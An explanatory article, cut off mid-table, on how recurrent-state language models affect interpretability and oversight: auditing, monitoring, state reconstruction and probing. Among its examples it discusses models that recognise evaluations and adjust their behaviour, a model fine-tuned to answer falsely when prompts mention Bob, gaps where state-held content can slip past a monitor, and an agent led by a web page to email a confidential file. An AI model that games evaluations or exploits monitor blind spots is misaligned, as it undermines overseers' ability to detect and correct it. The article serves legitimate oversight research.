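# Does a fixed-size recurrent state make AI models easier or harder to interpret and oversee?

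## Recurrent states, attention caches and what oversight needs

A language model processes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it predicts the next token using information kept from earlier ones. The transformer, the standard design since 2017, keeps a separate record of every past token, so its memory grows with the text. Other models keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each new token modifies. It is an open question whether such a state makes a model easier or harder to oversee and to interpret, which means working out what its internal activity represents.

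A fixed-size recurrent state could make a model easier to interpret and oversee because whatever a recurrent layer retains of the past must sit in one block of known size and location. That block is an obvious place to read, edit and audit what the model carries forward. It could also make the model harder to interpret and oversee, because the block mixes the contributions of all past tokens in the same numbers, so an observer cannot readily tell which token contributed what. A recurrent layer also lacks the table of weights between tokens that a transformer produces as it runs. Both arguments rest on the same arithmetic, which follows in full.

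### How a transformer draws on past tokens

A transformer is a stack of layers. At every token position a vector, which is just a list of numbers, passes up through the stack, and attention layers are the ones that move information from one position to another. At each position an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query. The key works like an address, the value is the content stored at that address, and the query is what the current token uses to search the addresses. To process token t, an attention head (one of several units that run side by side in the layer) multiplies the query qₜ with the key of every token so far. It then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

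yₜ = aₜ₁ v₁ + aₜ₂ v₂ + … + aₜₜ vₜ

The weights aₜ₁ to aₜₜ are the attention pattern at token t. Later tokens will need the same keys and values, so the model stores them in the attention cache, which engineers call the KV cache. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) reports that attention gives direct access to every preceding token, but that the cache grows in proportion to the text's length and the total computation grows with the square of that length.

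The cache is convenient for an observer because each slot comes from a known position in the text, so slot 57 comes from position 57. In the upper layers, however, the vector at position 57 already contains information from positions 1 to 56. The slot still identifies the position, but it is only a loose record of the word there.

### How a recurrent layer does it

A recurrent layer keeps no slots. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write its update in a general form that covers the whole Mamba family of models:

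sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, sₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous token, and sₜ is the updated state. Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept; a factor of this kind, computed from the current token, is called a gate. Bₜ converts the input into a form that can be added to the state, and the added term Bₜxₜ is called the write. Cₜ selects the layer's current output, yₜ, from the state, and this step is called the read. (The full formula also has a term that passes the current input straight to the output without changing the state.) In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer points out that the work per token is the same at the tenth token as at the millionth. An attention head, by contrast, has one more key to score at every step.

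Models define A, B and C differently, and the differences matter for interpretability. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, uses a diagonal update. Danielle and Paulo explain it line by line in an introduction for interpretability researchers. In the version with 2.8 billion parameters, the input to the update is a vector of 5,120 numbers, called channels, and each channel has its own state of 16 numbers. "Diagonal" means that the gate multiplies each of the 16 numbers by its own factor without mixing them. The factor is exp(Δₜ A), where A is a learned negative number and Δₜ is a positive step size that the layer computes from the current token, so the factor is always between 0 and 1. The layer writes Δₜ Bₜ times the channel's input to the state, and reads the state by weighting the 16 numbers by Cₜ and adding them up.

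The same Δₜ appears in the gate and in the write. If A = −1, a token with Δₜ = 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old number, while a token with Δₜ = 2 keeps about 14% and writes twenty times as strongly, other things being equal. So Δₜ, which is available at every token and in every channel, indicates how far the layer is replacing old content with new. The channels are less independent than they look, though, because Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ all depend on the whole input vector.

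Gated DeltaNet, from Yang and colleagues in 2024, uses a matrix update. Each head holds a matrix Sₜ that works as an associative memory: the layer stores a value under a key and later retrieves it with a query that resembles the key. The Qwen Team breaks the update at each token into steps:

1. Multiply the whole matrix by the gate αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, so that everything in it fades a little.
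2. Look up what the faded matrix currently returns for the new key kₜ, and subtract that from the new value vₜ. The difference is the error.
3. Add to the matrix a correction that stores a fraction βₜ of the error under kₜ. This fraction also lies between 0 and 1.
4. Read the result with the query: yₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ.

Put together, the first three steps give

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. The bracket erases part of what the matrix held under kₜ, and the last term puts in the new content.

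For example, suppose the matrix returns 10 for some key, and a new token arrives with the same key, the value 4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Fading lowers the 10 to 9. The error is 4 − 9 = −5, and the update adds half of it, so the matrix now returns 6.5. With β close to 1, it would return almost exactly 4, and the old value would be almost entirely overwritten. The value stored under a key at right angles to this one fades by a tenth but doesn't otherwise change. A key that partly overlaps also receives part of the correction, in proportion to the overlap, so the contents of the state begin to interfere with one another.

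In Gated DeltaNet, the write is the term βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ, which *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) removes and replaces in experiments on these models. It is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that every entry is the product of one number from the key and one from the value. For a state of 128 by 128, 256 numbers determine all 16,384 entries of the write. The model stores the sum of many such writes, which has no comparably short description.

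Old writes also change differently under the two rules. In Mamba, an old write can only shrink, each number at its own rate. In Gated DeltaNet it shrinks too, but a later token whose key overlaps with the old one can also remove part of it, so what remains depends on what the later text is about. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) describes KDA's main change as a finer-grained gate, with a separate decay factor for each channel of the key instead of Gated DeltaNet's single factor for the whole matrix.

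### The residual stream

An observer of a recurrent model can examine the residual stream at the same time as the recurrent state. The residual stream is the vector that passes up through the layers at each position. Every layer, whether attention or recurrent, takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. Much of the interpretability research on transformers has studied it. Wang and Reid describe the residual stream as belonging to one token, and the state as compressing everything up to that token.

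The recurrent state and the residual stream can hold different content. Content in the state that the current query does not select has no effect on yₜ, so it may be absent from the residual stream at this token and reappear two hundred tokens later, when a query selects it. A monitor that reads only the residual stream could miss it in the meantime. The residual stream can also hold content that the state lacks, since a layer can compute something at one token that no later recurrent layer writes to its state.

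The newest designs also change the residual stream. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Qwen Team widened it to four parallel branches, with a gate that controls how each layer reads them. Tools that assume one vector per position will need adapting before they work on such a model, whether or not it uses recurrence.

### Which current models use recurrent layers

This matters in practice because recurrent layers have spread beyond small research models, and they have spread because they save memory and time. Du's hybrid model, which combines recurrent layers with attention layers, cut the attention cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times faster at a context of a million tokens. Quality does not seem to suffer. The Qwen Team trained two otherwise similar 25-billion-parameter models, one with full attention in every layer and one with Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four. The hybrid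 scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks, with an average of 53.8 against 49.9. The team kept attention in the fourth layer because no fixed-size memory can reproduce attention's exact retrieval of an earlier token.

Using Gated DeltaNet for three of every four layers has become roughly standard at Alibaba. In Qwen3.5, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a quarter of the layers use full attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet. Deutscher's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (2026) reports that the company's flagship of November 2026, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, also combines Gated DeltaNet with a form of sparse attention. On December 4, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model with the latest Qwen architecture, built to run on local machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token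 context* (2026). With those weights, outside researchers can examine the smaller model's internals.

Moonshot has done the same with KDA. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, 69 of them KDA and 24 attention. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026 and keeps all 69 KDA layers. Its 24 attention layers are now sparse, with each query drawing on at most 2,048 selected positions (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). A second Chinese developer, Z.ai, uses Moonshot's layer in GLM-5.3-Flash, where it appears to fill 34 of 45 layers, according to the configuration file cited in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026).

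NVIDIA prefers the Mamba line. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models made up mostly of mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba-2 layers, a later version of Mamba, with only a few attention layers. The mixture-of-experts layers process each token separately and carry nothing between tokens. NVIDIA scaled this hybrid design up to 550 billion parameters in Nemotron 3 Ultra and kept the same mix of layers in the newer, smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

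Each of these models is a hybrid, so an overseer has three carriers of information to watch: the residual stream, the recurrent states and a reduced attention cache. Wang and Reid read the residual stream and the Mamba states of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning but not its cache, so they call their joint reading of that model incomplete.

### What oversight needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, offers a usable definition of "oversight", a term with many meanings. Its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It divides oversight into three tasks: auditing models for concerning behaviour before deployment, monitoring them while they operate, and investigating incidents afterwards. The executive summary, which Taylor (2026) posted under the same title, defines oversight as the ability to detect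 undesired behaviours or properties. This is a modest standard because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model as a whole.

Much oversight work doesn't examine a model's internals. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that can be inspected: the model's written reasoning, its external actions, its messages to other AI systems and its internal activations. The recurrent state belongs with the internal activations. Taylor's summary describes methods for inspecting activations as promising but immature, with simple probes (small classifiers trained to detect one property) beginning to appear in production and more advanced techniques still experimental.

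The summary also warns that future systems might store memories as vectors that people cannot read, whereas today's systems mostly use text. The warning is mainly about memory that outlasts a session, and a recurrent state ordinarily lasts for one conversation. But a developer could save the state and reload it in a later session, which would take few resources because the state has a fixed size. The system would then have the kind of lasting, unreadable memory that the summary describes.

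To oversee a model with a recurrent state, an auditor needs to be able to read the state and steer it. The auditor has the weights, chooses the inputs and can take time. *Reading* means turning the numbers in the state into words, or into a yes or no. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the model has recognised that it is under test, since models that notice an evaluation can adjust their behaviour to it, a problem Taylor's summary calls a growing threat to auditing. Reading establishes only that the information is there. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it, the auditor has to change that information and see what happens, which is *steering*.

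Monitoring also requires reading the model's memory, fast enough to keep up with live traffic. A fixed-size state is an advantage here because a probe on it takes the same number of inputs however long the conversation gets, while the input to a probe on the whole attention cache grows with every token.

An investigation starts with a bad output and works back to its cause. Suppose an agent reads a hundred web pages and then emails a confidential file to a stranger. The investigator wants to know which page contained the instruction to send it. This requires *attribution*, which means assigning shares of an output or a state to particular past tokens. In a transformer, the attention pattern offers a first lead, though it is imperfect evidence. A recurrent layer combines all hundred pages in the same matrix, so the investigator has to unroll the update by hand to get any token-to-token weights.

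The investigator may also ask what information the model still had available when it acted. We can call this *recovery* of what the model saw. The conversation log isn't enough, because it records only what went in and not what the model retained. An attention cache with nothing deleted still has an entry for every position, but a recurrent layer replaces its state at each token. SGLang's developers, who make software for running such models, describe Kimi K3's state as overwritten in place, and Young had to copy the cache before each test on Qwen3.5 for the same reason. An operator who wants the state from the moment of the incident must have saved it, or must run the logged text through the same weights again and stop at the right token. Either method recovers the state only as it was at that moment, so anything already erased from it by then is still missing.

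## What the state must carry and what it loses

The case for auditing a recurrent state is that an early token can affect a later one only through that state. Auditing the state helps a monitor more than an investigator, because the state can contain everything the model can still use from earlier input and yet have lost much of that input.

### The bottleneck argument

The argument has three premises:

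1. What the model computes at a token depends only on its weights, on that token and on whatever its layers have kept from earlier tokens. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation.
2. In a purely recurrent model, the layers keep only their recurrent states and their short convolution buffers. The buffers exist because a Mamba layer blends each channel's last few inputs before it updates the state, so it has to hold those inputs for a few tokens.
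3. Anything else reaches the model as visible text, including its own earlier output, which it reads back one token at a time.

A monitor that reads every state, every buffer and the text therefore covers every channel from the past to the future. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines a class of models in which earlier inputs affect later outputs only through the state, and it counts any buffer as part of that state.

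The conclusion follows from the premises, but meeting them requires extensive monitoring. Each layer has its own state, so a monitor that reads one layer out of 64 can miss information held in the others. The monitor must also read the buffers. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained small Mamba models to read a list of key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. In the circuit they found, the state can store a pair only after the buffer has brought the key together with the value that follows it. Readings must also be frequent. If the monitor reads the state every hundred tokens, content can enter, influence the output and fade between readings.

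A state can contain everything a model has retained from its input and still be hard to read. When Koren and colleagues plotted the state of one of their small models, they could see no clear pattern in it. They then multiplied the state on both sides by matrices built from the model's own weights, which produced a table of keys against values in which the stored pairs stood out. Finding those pairs took detailed knowledge of the model's algorithm, which researchers don't have for a 64-layer language model.

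A transformer's memory is also complete. If we replace the states and buffers in the second premise with the attention cache, the rest of the argument still holds, so completeness alone gives recurrent models no advantage. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) write that attention doesn't compress the context at all, whereas a recurrent model has to fit it into a smaller state. The advantage of recurrence for the monitor is that the complete memory stays the same size however long the context is.

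### How large the state is

That size is easy to work out for three models with similar parameter counts. Wang and Reid list 64 layers and a width of 2,560 for both the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Both have 5,120 channels per layer, and in Mamba-1 each channel holds the 16 numbers mentioned earlier. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, made larger states affordable, and the published code keeps 128 numbers per channel by default. (Several of the paper's smaller experiments use 64, which would halve the Mamba-2 figure below.)

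The transformer used for comparison, Pythia-2.8B, has 32 layers and the same width of 2,560 (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). Each layer caches one key and one value of that width for every token, so each token adds 2 × 32 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers to the cache.

| Model | Calculation | Numbers kept | Equivalent length of Pythia's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 64 × 5,120 × 16 | 5.2 million | 32 tokens |
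| Mamba-2 2.7B | 64 × 5,120 × 128 | 41.9 million | 256 tokens |
| Pythia-2.8B after 2,048 tokens | 2,048 × 163,840 | 335.5 million | 2,048 tokens |

Pythia's cache becomes larger than the Mamba-1 state after a sentence or two, and larger than the Mamba-2 state after a few paragraphs. Many newer transformers share keys and values between heads and so cache fewer numbers per token, which means it takes more text before their caches outgrow the Mamba states.

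A fixed-size state can still be large. One layer of this Mamba-2 model has 655,360 numbers in its state, 256 times as many as the residual stream has at one position. A probe on the whole state therefore takes fewer inputs than a probe on the whole cache only once the conversation is long enough.

### Why information goes missing

A memory of fixed size can't keep every possible history apart. In 2024 Jelassi and colleagues turned this observation into a limit on copying. Suppose a model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat it. If the state can take |S| different values, then

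error > 1 − |S| / Dᴸ

The proof works by counting. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so a model with |S| possible states can produce at most |S| different copies. There are Dᴸ strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols. With 1,000 possible states and 10,000 possible strings, the model must fail on at least 90% of the strings. To copy even half of all strings correctly, a model needs a state of roughly L × log₂ D bits, which grows in proportion to the string's length.

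For real models this limit is very loose. Mamba-1's state holds 5.2 million numbers, or about 84 million bits at 16 bits each. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so in principle the state could store about 5.2 million tokens. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example, in which a thousand 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens.

Actual Mamba models lose information long before they reach the capacity of their state. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text collection, the Pile. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied ordinary text much better than the largest Mamba. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a text harder to compress, the largest Mamba copied no 300-token string correctly. Such a string needs about 4,800 bits,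 less than 1/17,000 of what the model's state could hold. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at finding one person's number in a phone book once the book had 70 or more entries. Yet the Mamba models were slightly better than the Pythia models at predicting ordinary text, so a good score on next-token prediction is poor evidence of what a state retains.

If room isn't the problem, the loss must come from how the model encodes what it reads and how quickly it lets old content decay. Koren's small models lose information through their encoding because they store each pair in a direction of the state that is only nearly at right angles to the others. Looking up one pair therefore also picks up a small residue from every other pair. These residues partly cancel, but their sum still grows with the list until it drowns out the right answer. For reliable recall, the size of the state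 has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 16 pairs to 32 doubles the required size, and so does going from a vocabulary of about a thousand to one of about a million. Koren and colleagues also proved that no other encoding can make the required size grow more slowly.

How much a recurrent layer can recall depends on its design as well as the size of its state. *Transformers are SSMs* tested two-layer models on a similar recall task and found that recall improved each time the state grew, from 16 numbers per channel to 64 and then to 256. Mamba-2 also did much better than Mamba-1 when both had 16 numbers per channel, though the paper doesn't establish why. Results from 2024 on Mamba-1 are therefore not good estimates of what a current recurrent layer forgets.

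At every token, a gate multiplies what remains of earlier writes, so a gate of 0.99 leaves about 8% of a write after 256 tokens, while a gate of 0.9999 leaves 97%. Training determines how the gates respond to each token, and it can teach a model to retain information for a very long time. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to remember which token had followed a particular marker, and the model still answered perfectly on sequences of a million. In full-size models, Wang and Reid could still read some earlier words of an 80-word list from the state. If a token instead drives the gates so close to zero that rounding removes what is left, the state is reset. All earlier histories then end in the same state, and no later analysis of that state can tell them apart.

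What a model keeps also depends on whether the request comes before or after the text. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what followed it. When the short sequence was given before the string, Mamba handled strings much longer than any in its training, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. When it was given after the string, performance collapsed beyond the training length. An investigator's questions always come after the model has read the text for some other task, with no indication of which details would matter later.

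### Rebuilding text from a saved state

A direct way to find out what a state has kept is to try to turn it back into text. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, did this with Mamba-1 models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. A pretrained Mamba with frozen weights reads a passage of fixed length, between 4 and 256 tokens.
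2. The researchers take the final states and convolution buffers of all its layers. In these models the buffers add a quarter to the size of the states.
3. They load both into a second copy of the same model, the decoder, which has to write out the original passage.
4. They train only the decoder, on 200,000 passages from a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, and they train a separate decoder for each passage length.

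The score for a whole passage measures how much the reconstruction overlaps with the original, with 100 as a perfect match. For single tokens, Hossain and colleagues use an omission rate, which is one minus the ratio of the token's count in the reconstruction to its count in the original. The omission rate ignores position, so a number that appears in the wrong sentence still counts as retained.

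With the smallest model, the overlap was 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Its state has about 590,000 numbers, or 2,304 for each token of the longest passages, so a lack of space can hardly explain the loss. Larger models generally did better, though the one with 790 million parameters beat the one with 1.4 billion at two of the lengths. Tokens near the start of a passage went missing up to six times as often as tokens near the end. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the main text agrees with earlier work on decay.)

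The losses fell unevenly on different kinds of content:

| Test at 256 tokens | 130M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate, numbers in news text | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Omission rate, names of organisations in news text | 35.8% | 12.3% |

Every model lost numbers more often than any other part of speech, and organisations were the worst-preserved kind of name. For the smallest model, the overlap at this length was 69.7 on ordinary web pages, 41.6 on mathematics problems and 0.5 on sequences of random numbers. It was 65.3 on tweets in Standard American English and 59.7 on matching tweets in African American Vernacular English.

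Hossain and colleagues link these losses to rarity in the training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") appeared about 16,000 times, and determiners had the lowest omission rate. The smallest model also lost more from passages that were harder for it to predict. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because punctuation had one of the highest omission rates after numbers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, even though each punctuation mark appears far more often in the sample, on average, than each verb or adjective. The researchers had no way to count how often each dialect appears in the training data.

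The decoder can make the measured loss too high or too low. It may fail to extract information the state contains, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, so the omission rates may overstate the loss. It is also a language model and can guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words, which makes common words look better preserved than they are. Random numbers are almost impossible to guess, so they should be the most direct test of the state, but they are also unlike nearly everything in the decoder's training. Their score of 0.5 probably reflects both loss from the state and the decoder's difficulty with unfamiliar text. The results are stronger evidence of which kinds of content suffer most than of how much survives.

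Suppose an investigator has a saved state from an agent that transferred money to the wrong account, and the transcript is gone. On these results, a decoder might recover the subject of a short recent passage and much of its wording. But it would be most likely to get the amount, the account number and the company's name wrong, and the investigator needs those details. The errors would also be hard to spot, because nothing in the output distinguishes a recovered figure from an invented one. When the smallest model's decoder got a number in the news text wrong, the error averaged 8.4 times the true value. A reconstruction could suggest where to look for other records, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

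The investigator would also have to train a decoder in advance. A decoder works only with the weights of the model that produced the state, and training the one for the 1.4-billion-parameter model took several weeks on a single graphics card. Loading the state back into the original model and asking it questions takes less compute, but the model then gets the questions only after it has read the text, as in the phone-book test.

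Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a training objective that rewards the model for reconstructing its input. This approach has improved memory in older recurrent networks. Better reconstruction would reduce users' privacy, though. Even now, an operator who deletes transcripts but keeps the states hasn't fully deleted what users wrote.

This loss doesn't weaken the bottleneck argument for monitoring. Information lost from the states and buffers can't influence the model's next step unless it is still in the text. A full set of states contains what the model may still act on, which is what a monitor needs to check. For an investigator trying to find out what the model read, though, a transformer's cache is the better record.

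### The second carrier in hybrid models

The second premise of the bottleneck argument is false for every large model described earlier, because they are all hybrids and also have an attention cache. Adding the cache to what is monitored would repair the premise, but the complete memory would then grow with the text again.

A few attention layers are enough for the cache to outgrow the recurrent states. *Transformers are SSMs* describes a 2.7-billion-parameter hybrid with 58 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. If the attention layers cache keys and values at full width, each token adds 30,720 numbers to the cache. The recurrent states, with 128 numbers per channel, hold 38 million numbers in total. The cache becomes larger than the states after about 1,240 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens it is about 80 times as large.

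The cache also appears to hold the kind of content that pure recurrent models lose. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested whether three hybrids, AI21's Jamba and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma, could find a fact hidden in a long text. Each model processed the text normally, but the researchers switched off its attention layers while it wrote its answer. Accuracy fell to 0% in all three models, and giving the text and question twice didn't help. The models couldn't retrieve the fact from their recurrent states, even though those states had formed normally.

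Switching off attention also disturbs every later layer, so part of the failure could be general damage. A check on Jamba suggests this isn't the main cause. With no attention at all, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, but about 42 on MMLU, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers kept about 15% of the attention heads, retrieval stayed nearly perfect and the MMLU loss was only about six points.

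*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers took a small Llama transformer, kept 20 of its attention heads and converted the other 492 into recurrent heads. When they removed heads one at a time, they found that 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Some of this contrast comes from the design, since they had kept the 20 heads that mattered most for retrieval in the original model.

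Recurrent layers contribute to retrieval, although Michalak and Abreu conclude that they contribute nothing. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. When they disabled only the earliest recurrent layer and left all attention layers intact, accuracy fell to 5% or less.

They then tested what the recurrent layers contribute. They used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different queries, such as "banana" and "ginger". In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a group of three recurrent layers sits just before the attention layer that does the lookup. They copied this group's output at the final token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of pairs, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying the group's recurrent state also redirected the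 lookup. So the state carries information about which entry to look up, and attention retrieves that entry from the cache.

Because of this division, a monitor that reads only the recurrent states might detect that the model is about to look up a password without being able to tell what the password is. A monitor that reads only the cache would find the password among thousands of other entries, with no sign that the model was about to use it. The experiment used a very simple task, and it doesn't rule out that the states also hold a rough copy of the dictionary. Larger Qwen models spread the work over several groups of layers, so there may be no single state that reveals the target.

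Hybrid training may even leave less information in the recurrent states. *Transformers are SSMs* hypothesizes that a few attention layers help because the model no longer has to compress the whole context into its states. Replacing 6 of the 64 recurrent layers with attention improved the 2.7-billion-parameter model's predictions. Michalak and Abreu suspect that the recurrent layers of hybrids never develop even the imprecise memory that pure recurrent models have. None of these studies tested this by training Hossain's decoders on a hybrid's states and comparing the omission rates.

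Some hybrids keep a bounded memory. RecurrentGemma's attention layers cover only the latest 2,048 tokens, so its cache stops growing at that point. The bottleneck argument then applies if the monitor reads both the cache and the recurrent states, which together form a complete memory of fixed size. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has a limit of 2,048 positions, but it applies to each query separately. A later query may select any earlier position, so the model can't discard any of them. An operator who saved only the recurrent states of such a model, because they are small, would probably lose details such as an account number.

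## Reading concepts from the state

Rebuilding text from a state recovers what the model read, but an auditor often wants to know what the model inferred from it. For instance, a model may have inferred that it is being tested without any mention of this in the prompt or the reply. Researchers look for such concepts with probes and with lenses, which map internal activity to vocabulary words. Most of this work has been on transformers, so it was unclear at first whether the tools would work on recurrent models.

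### Lenses and probes on the residual stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried several of these tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the unembedding to it, the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The result shows what the model would predict if its remaining layers did nothing.

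A middle layer may represent the same content in different coordinates from the last layer, so the tuned lens adds a correction. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b so that decoding Ah + b, where h is the residual stream at that layer, gives a prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and for an RWKV model with 3 billion. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input words because these Mamba models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words. That design choice is unrelated to recurrence.

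The same researchers also repeated a harder test from earlier work on transformers, to see whether a probe can find the correct answer inside a model that gives a false one:

1. They fine-tuned copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on eleven tasks with two possible answers, several of them arithmetic. If the prompt mentioned "Alice", training rewarded the correct answer. If it mentioned "Bob", training rewarded systematic errors.
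2. They trained probes to detect the correct answer, using only easy questions from Alice prompts.
3. They applied those probes to hard questions from Bob prompts.

This setup imitates an overseer who can check a model's answers on easy, honest cases but needs to know the truth on hard cases where the output may mislead. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that used the difference between the average "true" vector and the average "false" vector scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text. A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM.

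The scores behind those averages range from 0.98 on one task to about 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks. Mamba also did slightly worse on a related test, in which a detector had to flag Bob prompts as unusual (0.76 to 0.82 depending on the probe, against 0.81 to 0.85 for the transformer). Overall, the two architectures were about equally easy to probe.

All of these lenses and probes took the residual stream as input. The results show that the standard tools still work on recurrent models, but they don't show whether anyone can read the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues left that question to future work.

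### The Jacobian lens

A tuned lens is also a poor tool for finding unspoken concepts, because training it to match the final prediction teaches it to skip to the end. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt required the model to work out "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a little over a third of the way up the network, with "Mars" further down its list. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved up the layers. It works as follows:

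1. Run the model, with its weights frozen, on a thousand passages of 128 tokens.
2. At a given layer and token, calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream would change each number in the last layer's residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over tokens and passages. Any one passage's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use that the passage makes of it. Averaging keeps the general part.
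4. To read a new vector, multiply it by the averaged matrix, apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, and sort the vocabulary by score.

The top words are those that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. Nobody trains the lens on examples of particular concepts, so it can find ones that the auditor didn't think to look for. In alignment tests of Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readings when a model had apparently recognised that the scenario was an evaluation.

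### Extending the lens to the state

In September 2026, Wang and Reid applied the same idea to recurrent states. They wrote out one layer's state as a list of numbers and calculated how a tiny change to each number would affect the last layer's residual stream. Averaging these effects gave them a matrix that converts a state into the final layer's coordinates, where the unembedding can turn it into words.

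The matrix for one Mamba-2 layer has about 1.7 billion entries, because the layer's state holds 655,360 numbers and the residual stream holds 2,560. Each of the 63 layers below the last needs its own matrix, so a model with 2.7 billion parameters requires roughly 106 billion entries in total. A monitor looking for a few chosen words could use far fewer, because each word corresponds to one direction in the state, which takes 655,360 numbers per layer.

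A change to the state at token t can affect the final layer by two routes. It can change the layer's output at t, or it can survive into the next state and change the output later. Wang and Reid calculate the total effect gₜ by working backwards from the last token:

gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁ Aₜ₊₁

Here rₜ is the effect through the current output, and Aₜ₊₁ is the gate at the next token. The gates weaken these later effects just as they weaken old writes. The full-path lens averages gₜ, so it includes everything the state may do later. The readout-only lens averages rₜ and leaves out the route through the layer's future states. Both lenses average over the read vectors of many tokens, so either can show stored content that the current token's read doesn't select.

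The state lens and the residual lens produce vectors in the same coordinates, so the two readings can be added. Wang and Reid got the best results on Mamba-2 when they scaled both vectors to the same length before adding them, a method they call the normalised joint readout.

### What the lens recovered

Testing the lenses requires prompts where the concept to be found is known in advance but is neither in the text nor the expected answer. Wang and Reid used six families of such prompts from Gurnee and colleagues, each with 55 to 107 prompts. In multihop prompts, the concept is an unstated fact needed to reach the answer. In order-of-operations prompts, it is an intermediate result in a calculation, and in typo prompts, it is the word that was misspelled. The multilingual family covers mappings between languages. In the poetry and association families, the reading is taken at a line break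 or a full stop, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

Each concept's score depends on its best rank in the vocabulary at any layer. First place scores 1, tenth place scores 0.5, and hundredth place or lower scores 0. As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens. Shuffling keeps the state's size and values the same, but the values no longer line up with the lens. If good scores came only from searching 63 layers of a very large vector, the shuffled state would score just as well.

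| Family | Mamba-2 residual stream | Mamba-2 state | Joint | Shuffled state | Pythia residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.470 |
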